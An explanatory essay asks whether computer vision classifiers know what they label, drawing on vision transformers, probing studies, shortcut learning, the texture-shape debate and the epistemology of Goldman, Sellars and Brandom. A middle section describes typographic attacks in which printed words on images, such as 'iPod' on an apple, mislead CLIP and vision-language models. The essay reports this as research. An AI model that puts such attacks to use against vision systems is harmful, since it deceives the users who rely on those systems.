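# Whether a computer vision system knows the objects it classifies, and which part of it carries that knowledge

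## How a vision system arrives at the label "apple"

Image classification means assigning a photograph to one of a list of categories, such as "apple", "pear" or "tennis ball". The best systems for this are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers by working through example images. Given a photograph of an apple on a table, such a network returns "apple" reliably enough that people say it knows what is in the picture.

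That way of talking raises two questions. Does the system know anything about apples, or does it only respond to them in a regular way, as a thermostat responds to a cold room? If it does know something, which part of it carries that knowledge? Alex Flint, an AI alignment researcher, has raised the same problem for physical systems in general by asking what it would take for knowledge to accumulate in one region of them. A vision system is a convenient test case because we can inspect every number inside it.

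### From pixels to scores

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. At 224 by 224 pixels, with one value each for red, green and blue, the photograph of the apple contains 150,528 of them. A high red value at one spot could come from an apple, a brick or a sunset, so the system must recognize the apple from how the values combine.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, the design most current systems build on. The network cuts the photograph into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, called patches, of which there are 196 here. It multiplies each patch's pixel values by a matrix to get a list of numbers, 768 of them in ViT-Base, then adds to it, number by number, a second list of the same length that marks the patch's position in the photograph. The network places one more list, the class token, in front of these 196. The class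 token starts out the same for every photograph and ends up representing the whole picture.

These 197 lists pass through 12 layers. In each layer an attention step first mixes the lists: the list for a patch of red skin takes in numbers from the list for the stalk, in proportions that the layer computes from the lists themselves. A small two-layer network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) then reworks each list on its own. The layer adds both results to what came in instead of replacing it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the arithmetic of layer ℓ is

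z′ = z(ℓ−1) + attention(z(ℓ−1))

z(ℓ) = z′ + MLP(z′)

where z(ℓ) stands for all 197 lists after that layer.

After the twelfth layer, the network keeps only the class token's list of 768 numbers. A final matrix, the classification head, turns these numbers into a score for each category. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all categories. With three categories, scores of 5 for "apple", 3 for "pear" and 1 for "tennis ball" become 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. The label is the category with the highest probability. Because the probabilities must add up to one across the categories, a photograph of something outside them, such as a doorknob, also gets one of their labels.

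### Weights and activations

Two sorts of number take part in this calculation, and any answer about where knowledge lies depends on keeping them apart.

The weights are the numbers that training sets. ViT-Base has about 86 million of them, mostly matrix entries. Training starts with random weights, runs photographs through the network, compares the resulting probabilities with the correct labels, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the correct labels more probable. After many repetitions, training stops and the weights stay the same for every image. The activations are the numbers that the network computes from one photograph using those weights. Each layer of ViT-Base produces 151,296 of them (197 × 768), and they differ from one photograph to another.

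Researchers often call the proportions in which an attention step mixes the patches "attention weights", but the network computes them afresh for each image, so by the definition above they are activations.

A component is any part of the network that one can examine separately, and it can consist of either sort of number. It may be a layer, a unit (one position in the list of 768), a direction (a fixed weighted combination of units), an attention head (one of the 12 attention operations that run in parallel in each layer of ViT-Base), or a set of weights.

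### What the training supplies

Two networks with the same layout can hold different information about apples because they were trained on different material. In the simplest case, developers train a classifier on labelled photographs. ImageNet, the standard collection, has 1.3 million of them in 1,000 categories. This training supplies only one kind of information about a category, which is the set of photographs that belong to it. The network outputs a position in a list, and the developers keep the table that pairs, say, position 412 with "apple", so the word itself plays no part in the training.

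*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) uses no labels or text, partly because a caption only approximates what a picture contains. Training uses 142 million images and two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. Both copies receive crops of the same photograph, and training pushes the student's output towards the teacher's. The student also receives the photograph with some patches blanked out and has to match the teacher's output for those patches. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. The result is a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers that other systems can use. The encoder has no categories, so someone has to train a classifier on top of it to get the word "apple". Its successor, *DINOv3* (2025), also needs no manual annotation.

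A vision system can learn to connect images with words from captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers. For a batch of N image-text pairs, training makes the lists more similar for the N true pairings and less similar for the N² − N false ones. The resulting system, CLIP, classifies the apple photograph by encoding the names of the candidate categories as text and picking the name whose list is closest to the image's, so the categories can be chosen after training. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an older network, without using any of the labelled photographs ResNet-50 was trained on.

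SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP, judges separately whether each image and text match. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) adds captioning and the student-teacher exercises to the training. Given only the category names, the largest SigLIP 2 model picks the right ImageNet category for 85.0 per cent of test photographs, compared with 75.5 per cent for a large CLIP model.

A vision-language model joins a vision encoder to a language model so that a user can ask about an image and get an answer in words. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) built one whose parts are unusually distinct. An encoder of about 400 million weights turns the patches into lists of numbers. A projector of 50 million weights converts each list into the form the language model uses for incoming words. GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion weights and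 no vision of its own, then processes the converted patches together with the question. Lee and colleagues trained only the projector. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three-part layout, with a SigLIP 2 encoder that the developers trained further.

The encoder determines which visual information reaches the language model, as Yang, Tang and colleagues point out in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Encoders also differ in how easily a language model can use their output. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compares DINOv3 with an encoder whose training had included language. DINOv3 excelled at purely visual tasks, but the vision-language model built with it learned slowly. Some vision-language models have no separate encoder. The 12-billion-weight model in the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report*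 (2026) replaces a 550-million-weight encoder with a single matrix multiplication and leaves the rest of the processing to the language model.

### Information in bits

To compare components one needs a measure of how much each could reveal about the object in the photograph. Suppose the photograph shows one of eight objects, all equally likely: an apple, a pear, a lemon, an orange, a tennis ball, a brick, a mug or a shoe. Someone who has not looked can find out which by asking yes/no questions that halve the list each time ("Is it a fruit?"), from eight to four to two to one. That takes three questions, and the uncertainty is three bits. The general formula, called entropy, is

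H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of object x. With eight objects at 1/8 each it gives 8 × 1/8 × 3 = 3. If the apple turned up half the time and the other seven shared the rest, the entropy would drop to 2.4 bits, because a good first guess would more often be right.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A)

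Here A is the activation of some component, and H(X|A) is the average uncertainty about the object that remains once A is known. A unit that is active for the four fruits and inactive for the other objects carries one bit, because reading it cuts eight candidates to four. A unit that is active only for apples carries just 0.54 bits, even though it detects apples perfectly, because it is inactive seven times in eight, and that still leaves seven candidates.

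Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used a similar example, a photograph of the savannah that may or may not contain a lion. Whether the lion is there is at most one bit of information. They also discussed the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that if each layer computes its activations only from the layer before, no layer can carry more information about the object than the pixels did. Mutual information is therefore an awkward guide to networks, because by this measure processing never helps. It assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out "apple" from the raw pixel values. Other measures drop that assumption, such as a count of the yes/no questions an observer can answer with limited effort.

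### Probes

Alain and Bengio used probes, which are small predictors trained on a network's activations to test what can be read from them. To fit a probe, a researcher keeps the network's weights fixed, runs photographs with known contents through it, and records the activations h at one layer. The researcher then fits a matrix W and a list of offsets b so that softmax(Wh + b) gives a high probability to the right category, and scores the probe on photographs that weren't used to fit it. On ResNet-50, with ImageNet's 1,000 categories, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99 per cent of the time. The error was still 77 per cent halfway through the network and fell to 31 per cent after the last block. Later layers cannot contain more information about the category than the pixels do, so the falling error shows that a weighted sum can pick out more of that information.

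Probes can also show where a network processes images when its architecture doesn't make this clear. Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, probed for 31 everyday concepts and held back a quarter of the samples for scoring. In the Gemma model without an encoder, probe accuracy was 8.4 per cent where the patches enter and 95.5 per cent at layer 21. In Qwen3-VL it was already 94.2 per cent at the point of entry, because the encoder had organised the visual information beforehand.

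Which data to hold out from a probe's training depends on the property being tested. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tested probes for an object's typical colour on classes absent from their training, so that memorising each class's colour could not help. It tested probes for the class itself on held-out images of the training classes, because a probe cannot name a class it was not trained on.

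A probe's high score needs a baseline for comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the usual baselines, including probes on the same network with random weights, which often do surprisingly well. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on arbitrary labels as well as real ones. They used the difference in accuracy, which they called selectivity, to check that the probe had not simply learned the task itself. A low score can also mislead. Hue is circular, so red lies at both ends of the hue scale, and a linear probe cannot follow the jump from one end to the other. For this reason, linear probes on DINOv3 made errors at both ends of the scale in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026). Belinkov also stresses that even a well-controlled success does not show whether the network itself uses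 the information the probe has read.

### Three things "it knows apples" can mean

Saying that a vision system knows apples can mean that it can sort apples from other things, that it knows the object in a particular photograph is an apple, or that it knows facts about apples, such as that they grow on trees, that people eat them, and that they taste sweet. A system may have one of these kinds of knowledge without another, and we would look for each in a different part of the network.

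When a network processes a picture of an apple and then a picture of a pear, its weights are the same in both runs. If it registers an apple in the first picture but not in the second, the difference must be in its activations.

A person knows what apples are like even with no apple in sight. Between two photographs, a network has no activations, only weights, so if it knows such things in this standing sense, the weights must hold the knowledge. One can test this claim by keeping the photographs fixed and varying the weights. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) did this in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, using 1,854 kinds of object and 278 attributes, such as "tastes sweet" or "grows on trees". GPT-4o, a language model, filled in which attributes apply to which objects. The researchers averaged each encoder's last-layer activations over photographs of an object, fitted one probe per attribute and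 scored it on objects not used to fit it. The score balances misses against false alarms and subtracts the score expected from guessing. A trained SigLIP encoder reached 50.1, DINOv2 44.5, and a SigLIP encoder with random weights 15.4. The two SigLIP encoders received the same photographs, so the difference between their scores comes from the weights.

In a cruder demonstration, Lee and colleagues' vision-language model correctly answered 42.3 per cent of the questions in MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice test about images, with the images removed. Guessing would score 12.2 per cent. The difference can only come from the wording of the questions and the information stored in the model's weights.

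Oneata and colleagues caution that a probe for "tastes good" may detect only whether something is food, because everything that tastes good in their collection is also food, and food is recognisable by sight. The link to taste also comes from the probe's training. The encoder only places apples near other things that people like to eat.

A vision system shows its ability to sort apples from other things over many photographs. The weights determine that ability, and the activations carry out the sorting one image at a time. A system can sort apples well while knowing little about what apples are like. One of the networks that Oneata and colleagues compared, a Max ViT classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, has a reported ImageNet accuracy of 85.2 per cent, slightly above SigLIP's 83.2. On the attributes it scored 29.0, the lowest of the trained encoders. Training on labels may not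 fully explain the low score, since SigLIP's training set was about three thousand times larger, and the same classifier scored 43.3 when trained on 14 million labelled images.

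## Whether correct labels show knowledge

Most people who credit a vision system with knowing apples have seen only its labels. Spelled out, their reasoning runs like this:

1. When a reliable process leads a system to classify a thing correctly, the system knows what that thing is.
2. The classifier has correctly labelled this photograph "apple", and it did so by a reliable process.
3. Therefore the classifier knows that this photograph shows an apple.

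The conclusion follows if the premises are true, though it covers only what is in this photograph.

### Knowledge as reliability

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the best-known defence of the link between reliability and knowledge. Earlier theories mostly concerned a person's reasons for a belief, but Goldman focused on how the belief was formed. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), he proposed that a belief is justified, as knowledge requires, if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Seeing in good light, remembering and careful reasoning tend to do this, while guessing and wishful thinking do not. His theory, called reliabilism, does not require the process to be perfect, but he left the required success rate vague.

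Reliabilism explains why a lucky correct guess is not knowledge. It also allows that small children and animals know things they could not defend in an argument, and it suits skilled perception, whose workings the perceiver often cannot describe. The standard example is the chick sexer, who sorts day-old chicks by sex with high accuracy and, in the philosophers' version, has no idea how. Anyone who grants that the chick sexer knows which chicks are male cannot deny that the classifier knows merely because it gives no reasons. One can still doubt that a label amounts to a belief, as Robert Brandom does with his example of a parrot that says "red" in front of red things. But that doubt is about concepts, and the argument from outputs has other problems even without it.

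Goldman himself had already described the standard difficulty in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976). Henry is driving through the countryside with his son, naming what they pass, and he points out a barn. It is a real barn, but the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look just like barns from the road. Henry doesn't know about the façades and hasn't yet passed one. Goldman concludes that Henry doesn't know the object is a barn, although he would have known it in ordinary countryside. On his account, a person knows by sight what something is only if they can tell it apart from the relevant alternatives, and façades become relevant when there are many of them nearby.

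Henry's eyesight and the barn are the same in both places, but the range of cases used to measure his accuracy differs. Suppose the district has nineteen façades for every barn. Henry calls all of them barns, so he is right one time in twenty there and every time at home. The same problem arises for an apple classifier when some of the objects are wax apples. If "wax apple" isn't among its categories, it will probably label them "apple", and its accuracy on apple-like things will depend on whether the photographs come from an orchard or from a shop that sells table decorations.

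In *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments* (2014), David Colaço, Wesley Buckwalter and colleagues report that most members of the public they surveyed disagreed with Goldman. They credited the person in such cases with knowledge, though less readily than in ordinary cases. One can agree with them about Henry and still accept the arithmetic, and with it the point that "reliable" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which cases it covers.

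A related question is which process to rate. When a network labels an apple, the same act can be an instance of classifying ImageNet photographs, classifying photographs from a phone, and responding to round red things, each with its own success rate. Goldman noticed this problem in 1979, and philosophers now call it the generality problem. Developers who report a classifier's accuracy have chosen one process to rate, usually classifying photographs gathered in the same way as the training photographs.

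### A watermark and a paper label

How much this matters in practice became clear from a classifier of horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two systems on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 categories of object. One was a deep neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the edge patterns in small areas of a picture and passes the summary to a linear classifier. Over all categories the network was clearly better. On horses the two were nearly level: the network reached an average precision of 81.60 per cent and the Fisher-vector classifier 80.45. (Average precision measures how consistently a system ranks the pictures that contain the object above those that don't.)

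Lapuschkin and colleagues then worked out how much each pixel had contributed to the "horse" score. The neural network's score came mostly from the horse and its rider. Much of the Fisher-vector classifier's score came from the lower left of the picture, where about one in five of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag. When the researchers edited the tag out of one of these photographs, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer found a horse, but the neural network's answer did not change. The Fisher-vector classifier found a horse in a photograph of a sports car in a meadow after they pasted the tag onto it.

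The tag accounts for only part of the classifier's success. The researchers grouped the pixel maps and found that the classifier also responded to horses with riders and to the hurdles at show-jumping events. The neural network had a different weakness, recognising some aeroplanes partly by the plain blue strips that the software had added at the edges to make the pictures square.

Researchers call this shortcut learning, meaning that a system learns a rule that works for the photographs at hand but fails on the wider range of cases people care about. Ordinary testing often misses it because the test photographs usually come from the same collection as the training ones. The horse photographs in the PASCAL test set had the tag too, so relying on it raised the score, and nobody noticed for almost a decade. Henry responds to barns, but the Fisher-vector classifier could report a horse in a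 tagged photograph that had none, as it did with the sports car.

The other famous case comes from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), which tested CLIP on photographs of household objects with wrong handwritten labels stuck to them. CLIP correctly classified a Granny Smith apple, but when the apple had a piece of paper on it that read "iPod", CLIP classified it as an iPod. Gizmodo reported that CLIP gave this answer a higher score than it had given the correct one. Such a system can easily classify a bare apple. In a later tutorial, AutoGluon's *Zero-Shot Image Classification with CLIP*, a photograph of one scored 99.85 per cent for "Granny Smith" against five alternatives that included "iPod".

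Goh and colleagues found units in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name. A Spider-Man unit, for example, responds to the costumed hero, a picture of a spider and the word "spider". According to OpenAI's account of the work, a string of dollar signs activates a unit that also responds to piggy banks, which is enough to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

To measure how often such tricks succeed, Goh and colleagues printed a word eight times across each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing 7 or 8 per cent of the pixels. When the word was "trash", the model classified 95.4 per cent of the photographs as waste containers. The attack succeeded on 62.2 per cent with "shark" and on 46.5 per cent with "meow", which was meant to produce the label "Siamese cat". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also gives the scores for a single picture of a chihuahua.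 "Chihuahua" was the top label at 17.5 per cent before the attack, but fell to 1.5 per cent when "pizza" was printed over the dog, while "pizza" scored 83.7 per cent.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in the Alignment Newsletter that a wrong label doesn't show that CLIP fails to recognise the apple. CLIP had to complete a caption with exactly one category from a list, and the list had no entry for an apple with a note on it. CLIP might well have detected both the fruit and the note but had no way to report both. Shah later added that, according to a reader, wording the candidate captions more carefully greatly reduced these errors. CLIP does encode the writing. *Dyslexify* (2025) found that linear probes on the last layer of several CLIP models identified the word printed on a picture more than 99 per cent of the time.

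Shah's objection is good, but it also weakens the argument from outputs, because a correct label can be as misleading about what a system knows as a wrong one. In an experiment described in the same newsletter, Stanislav Fort put the correct name on every picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37 to 100 per cent. This score is very little evidence that CLIP can recognise a deer, since the written word would have been enough, yet if we judged by outputs alone we would have to credit CLIP with perfect knowledge of all ten categories.

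The Fisher-vector technique is no longer used for this purpose, and the CLIP model that Goh and colleagues tested dates from 2021, but writing in an image can still mislead newer models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, reports that misleading text in the picture lowered accuracy by 26 per cent on average across 99 vision-language models tested on the SCAM benchmark.

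### Texture or shape

A longer dispute concerns what image classifiers rely on in ordinary photographs without watermarks or attached notes.

Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested convolutional networks, or CNNs, which pass small filters across the picture and were the standard design before vision transformers. They used a program that repaints one picture in the surface pattern of another to make images with the shape of one category and the texture of another. In the best-known image, a cat with the skin of an elephant, people see a cat, but a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave "Indian elephant" 63.9 per cent, "indri", a kind of lemur, 26.4 and "black swan" 9.6. From many such images they concluded that these networks classify mainly by texture, whereas people classify by shape. The same ResNet-50 came to rely on shape after training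 on a repainted version of ImageNet, so the network's design was not the cause of the texture bias.

If that is right, a classifier that labels apples correctly may be responding to their glossy, speckled skin and hardly at all to their outline.

Researchers later questioned the test because the repainting covers the whole picture, including the background, so the images contain far more elephant skin than cat outline. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) describes an experiment that turned the backgrounds white and then restored the texture in steps. The network's preference for texture rose linearly with the amount of texture in the background. It also rose with the size of the object, as one would expect, since doubling an object's size doubles the length of its outline but quadruples the area its texture fills.

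Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised the same complaint about backgrounds and added two more. The repainted images carry over colours and bits of contour along with the texture, so any of these may explain an answer of "elephant". The people in the original study answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. A deeper objection is that a network may prefer one cue over a conflicting one just because it is more conspicuous, without depending on it in normal photographs.

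They therefore removed cues one at a time. Starting from 800 photographs in 16 categories, they made four altered versions of each. Cutting the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroys the overall outline. A 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts, so an apple's stalk may end up far from its dimple. A smoothing filter that keeps edges removes fine texture, and a grey version removes colour. Twenty people saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose from a list of names, and the networks classified the same pictures. The table shows what percentage of their original accuracy the people and the networks kept.

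| | Overall outline destroyed | Parts broken up | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the basic ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape, meaning the form of parts such as an ear or a stalk, and that better training greatly reduces this dependence. The comparison down each column is sound because people and networks saw images damaged in the same way, but the comparison across a row is weaker because shuffling removed more of the shape than smoothing removed of the texture. In the researchers' measurements, made with nearly the same settings, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling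 on the 6 by 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. This difference may explain some of the gap between 79.5 and 27.6. The researchers acknowledge that neither operation removes its target completely, and that shuffling adds block edges that no natural photograph has.

The visual features a network relies on also depend on what it has learned to classify. Colour mattered more in ResNet-50 networks trained on medical images, while texture mattered more in those trained on aerial and satellite images.

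Both groups studied only the outputs of much the same kind of network, but reached opposite conclusions about the rule it follows because they tested it on different cases. CLIP comes closest to people of all the networks tested, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that training on captions may be the reason. None of their alterations added writing to the picture. If one had, CLIP would presumably have looked much less like people.

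### Where more tests help, and where they stop helping

Suppose a classifier sorts cats from dogs without a mistake. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, points out that its behaviour fits the rule "pointy ears mean cat, floppy ears mean dog" and fits "slitted pupils mean cat, round pupils mean dog" just as well. Budding uses the philosopher Martin Davies's term for this and says that a system conforms to a rule when its answers match the rule. On Davies's account, tacit knowledge requires more than conformity. Conformity is a weak condition, because a system can conform to several rules at once, and systems that work in quite different ways can conform to the same rule.

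Someone who judges a classifier by its outputs can reasonably reply, up to a point, that the early tests were too narrow and that broader ones would solve the problem. For example, if a classifier labels a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils "dog", it isn't following the rule about pupils. Taking the tag off the horse photograph and putting a note on the apple were tests of this sort. Correctly labelling apples that are cut, wax-coated, painted blue, half hidden or covered in misleading notes is far stronger evidence that a system recognises apples than passing ImageNet.

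In practice, it is hard to know what to try. Nobody thought of removing the copyright tag until the pixel maps, which came from inside the classifier, highlighted it. Budding adds that even after the new photograph has eliminated one rule, the remaining rule only describes what the system does. It doesn't identify what inside the system causes that behaviour, so it doesn't show what to alter to change it.

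In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation short enough to fit into that time. Each time the user types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far, and types the next line. Its replies are all sensible, but Block held that the machine has about as much intelligence as a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking.

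The construction is simpler for vision. In principle, one could run a trained classifier on every possible photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and record the labels in a table. If each of the 150,528 values in a photograph can take 256 levels, the table has 256 to the power of 150,528 entries, a number about 362,500 digits long. A machine that looks pictures up in this table will give every picture, including those of wax apples and mislabelled apples, the same label as the classifier, so no test that only compares their labels can tell the two apart. Their success rates are also equal over any range of cases, so a reliabilist who says that the classifier knows when a picture shows an apple must say the same of the table. Some would accept this. Block was arguing about intelligence, and a table may seem a better candidate for knowledge than for thought.

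A list pairing every possible image with its label could never be built, because it would need far more entries than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. ViT-Base has 86 million weights, so when a network of that size correctly labels photographs that were not in its training data, it must be using a procedure far more compact than such a list. Good results on varied new pictures are therefore evidence that a network contains some compact procedure, but they don't show which one.

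Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied small networks that draw pictures. Such a network receives the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it over all positions produces a picture. The picture shows the network's output for every input on the grid at once, which is never possible with a classifier. The networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking their favourites from a set of 15, and the program randomly altered the networks behind those favourites to make the next set. Kumar and colleagues examined three pictures in detail: an apple, a skull and a butterfly.

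For each picture, the researchers converted the original network into regular layers and built a second network with the same layout. They gave the second network random weights and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the picture's colours on a grid of 256 by 256 pixels. After 100,000 rounds of training, the pictures from the second networks were effectively identical to the originals.

The two apple networks have little in common internally. The one from Picbreeder has separate units for the background, the body of the apple and the stalk, and combines them in later layers. Kumar and colleagues found a single weight in it that swings the stalk around the top of the apple without changing the rest of the image. In the trained copy, nearly every unit contributes to every part of the image, and changing one weight often distorts the body, the stalk and the colour together. Kumar and colleagues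 call this organisation fractured and entangled, and they call a network that has it an imposter.

Using the skull, Kumar and colleagues tested whether the copy is just as orderly but has its order spread over many units, where looking at them one at a time would miss it. They re-expressed the activations along the directions in which they vary most, and they also changed weights in random combinations instead of individually. The copy looked slightly tidier in the first check, but both checks still showed a large difference between the networks. A more serious limit is scale, because these are tiny networks that draw one picture each. The idea that large vision systems resemble the imposter is a hypothesis.

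Someone who thinks outputs are enough could compare the colours between the grid points, where the original and the copy may well disagree. A disagreement would prove that the networks differ, but it wouldn't show which one has a separate part for the stalk. They could also train both networks on a new task, such as an apple with a longer stalk, and compare how fast they learn. Kumar and colleagues expect the orderly network to learn faster. But further training changes the weights, so this experiment goes beyond the outputs of the existing networks.

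The same uncertainty arises with larger systems once they stop making visible mistakes. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to add three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it was right all three times. With three chickens, two ducks and four geese it was wrong all three times, which suggests that it had no single procedure for addition. GPT-4 gets both right. It may have acquired one procedure that works for any object, or it may still use separate procedures that now cover more cases. Either would produce the same answers to such sums.

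## What it takes to have the concept of an apple

A full description of how a system produces the label "apple" would not settle whether the label amounts to a belief. Believing that something is an apple requires the concept of an apple, and philosophers disagree about what it takes to have that concept. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave a demanding answer in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), which ties concepts to reasoning, and Robert Brandom developed the idea. On their view, a system can sort apples perfectly without having the concept of an apple.

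### A parrot that says "red"

Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, explains the view with a parrot trained to say "That's red" in exactly the circumstances in which a competent speaker would say it. The parrot and the speaker share what Brandom calls a reliable differential responsive disposition, meaning that they reliably respond to red things differently from other things. Brandom agrees that nobody could know by looking that something is red without such a disposition. But the disposition can't be enough for that knowledge, because too many things have one. Iron rusts in some surroundings and not in others, so in a thin sense it sorts them into two kinds, and thermostats and land mines do much the same.

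The parrot does not understand what follows from its words. A person who says that something is red will accept that it is coloured and deny that it is green, and would also call it red on learning that it was scarlet. The person can give the remark as a reason for another claim, and can be asked for a reason for the remark itself. Sellars and Brandom call this the game of giving and asking for reasons. The parrot does not take part in that game, though a person who overhears it can draw conclusions from the noise it makes, as they would from the reading on a gauge.

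Brandom accepts that people can report that a tomato is red straight from looking, without inferring it. But he claims that this counts as a report about redness only because the speaker could go on to reason with it. On this view, nobody can have just one concept, since grasping "red" involves grasping others, such as "coloured" and "green". Brandom also finds a second requirement in Sellars, that the speaker endorses the claim and so takes on a commitment that other people can hold them to.

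Inference also settles what a report is about. A trained physicist can look into a cloud chamber and report a mu meson, a particle that leaves a hooked vapour trail there. The particle, the trail and the image on the physicist's retina occur together, so the physicist responds reliably to all three. Brandom holds that the report is about the particle because of what the physicist would conclude from the report, for example that the thing is much smaller than a finger, which doesn't follow from something's being a vapour trail.

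### What follows from "apple" for a classifier

In his chapter, Brandom imagines that with enough training he might learn to sort pieces of broken pottery into two piles, "ping" and "pong", so that every Toltec piece landed in the first and every Aztec piece in the second. If he had no idea who the Toltecs or Aztecs were, replacing the nonsense words with the right names would teach him nothing. The chapter does not discuss image classifiers, but one trained on numbered categories is in much the same position. If someone swapped "apple" and "pear" in the developers' table, so that position 412 read "pear", no calculation in the network would change.

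A system that only outputs the word "apple" therefore infers nothing from it, because the calculation ends with the label. It is the user who infers that the thing is a fruit, that it probably has pips and that it isn't a pear.

In a classifier that uses the softmax function, "apple" rules out "pear" only in the sense that a higher probability for one category leaves less for the others, whatever the categories mean. If a developer added "fruit" to the list, "apple" would compete with it just as it competes with "tennis ball", although every apple is a fruit. SigLIP scores how well each text fits the image separately, so it can give high scores to both "apple" and "fruit", but it does not compute the score for "fruit" from the score for "apple".

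The physicist's case also raises doubt about whether the label concerns apples at all. A classifier that responds reliably to apples also responds reliably to apple-like surfaces and to certain arrangements of pixel values. It makes no inferences that single out one of these. When it labels a wax apple "apple", people count this as a mistake because of what they mean by the word. If they had named the category "things that look like apples", the same output would have been correct.

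A person who says that an apple only looks red is being cautious. Sellars explains such remarks with a story about John, who sells ties. After John's shop gets electric light, he finds that ties he would call green often turn out to be blue in daylight. He learns to say "it looks green", which expresses his inclination to call the tie green without claiming that it is. John holds back because of something he believes about the lighting. A classifier that gives "apple" a probability of 55 per cent has no such belief, so its low probability is not this kind of caution, and someone else has to decide whether 55 per cent is enough to act on.

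A vision-language model, by contrast, can answer questions about the apple in a photograph. It can answer that the apple is a fruit, that it grew on a tree and that it is therefore not a tennis ball, and it can use any of these answers in further reasoning. In the model that Lee and colleagues built, separate components provide the two abilities that Sellars distinguished. The encoder responds differently to apples and pears, while the language model supplies the connections between words. Brandom describes people who similarly learn a concept, such as that of the mu meson, purely by reasoning with it, and then learn to apply it on sight. On this reading, the projector between the encoder and the language model lets the model use a concept of apples, learned from text, in observation.

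That covers the inferences but not the endorsement. On Brandom's account, whether a vision-language model itself makes claims depends on how people treat it. People ask these models for reasons, but when an answer causes harm, they mostly hold a developer or a user responsible.

### Infants, dogs and Alex the parrot

By this standard, a dog doesn't know there is food in its bowl, and a one-year-old doesn't know she is holding an apple. Many people would reject the standard rather than accept these conclusions.

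Brandom accepts much of the consequence. He distinguishes sentience, the awareness that animals show when they respond to their surroundings, from sapience, which involves classifying things under concepts. Following Hegel, he allows that an animal takes something as food by eating it, but he denies that this amounts to knowing that something is so.

Brandom thinks there is no exact number of inferences a child must be able to make to have a concept. If a two-year-old says "The house is on fire", we don't take him to be claiming that it is, because he can't yet tell what would count for or against it. When a five-year-old says the same words, we ask how she knows and what we should do. A child has to reason with a word well enough for other people to start holding her responsible for what she says, and they decide when that is. Brandom compares this to the age at which a signature commits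 someone to a mortgage. Some seventeen-year-olds understand mortgages better than some twenty-two-year-olds, but the community is not making a mistake when it binds only the older ones.

This makes the boundary less arbitrary for children, but it means that whether a child has a concept depends partly on the adults around her. Someone who wants to know what is going on in her head may feel that this answers a different question. It also does not settle the dog's case, because nobody treats a dog's behaviour as a set of claims.

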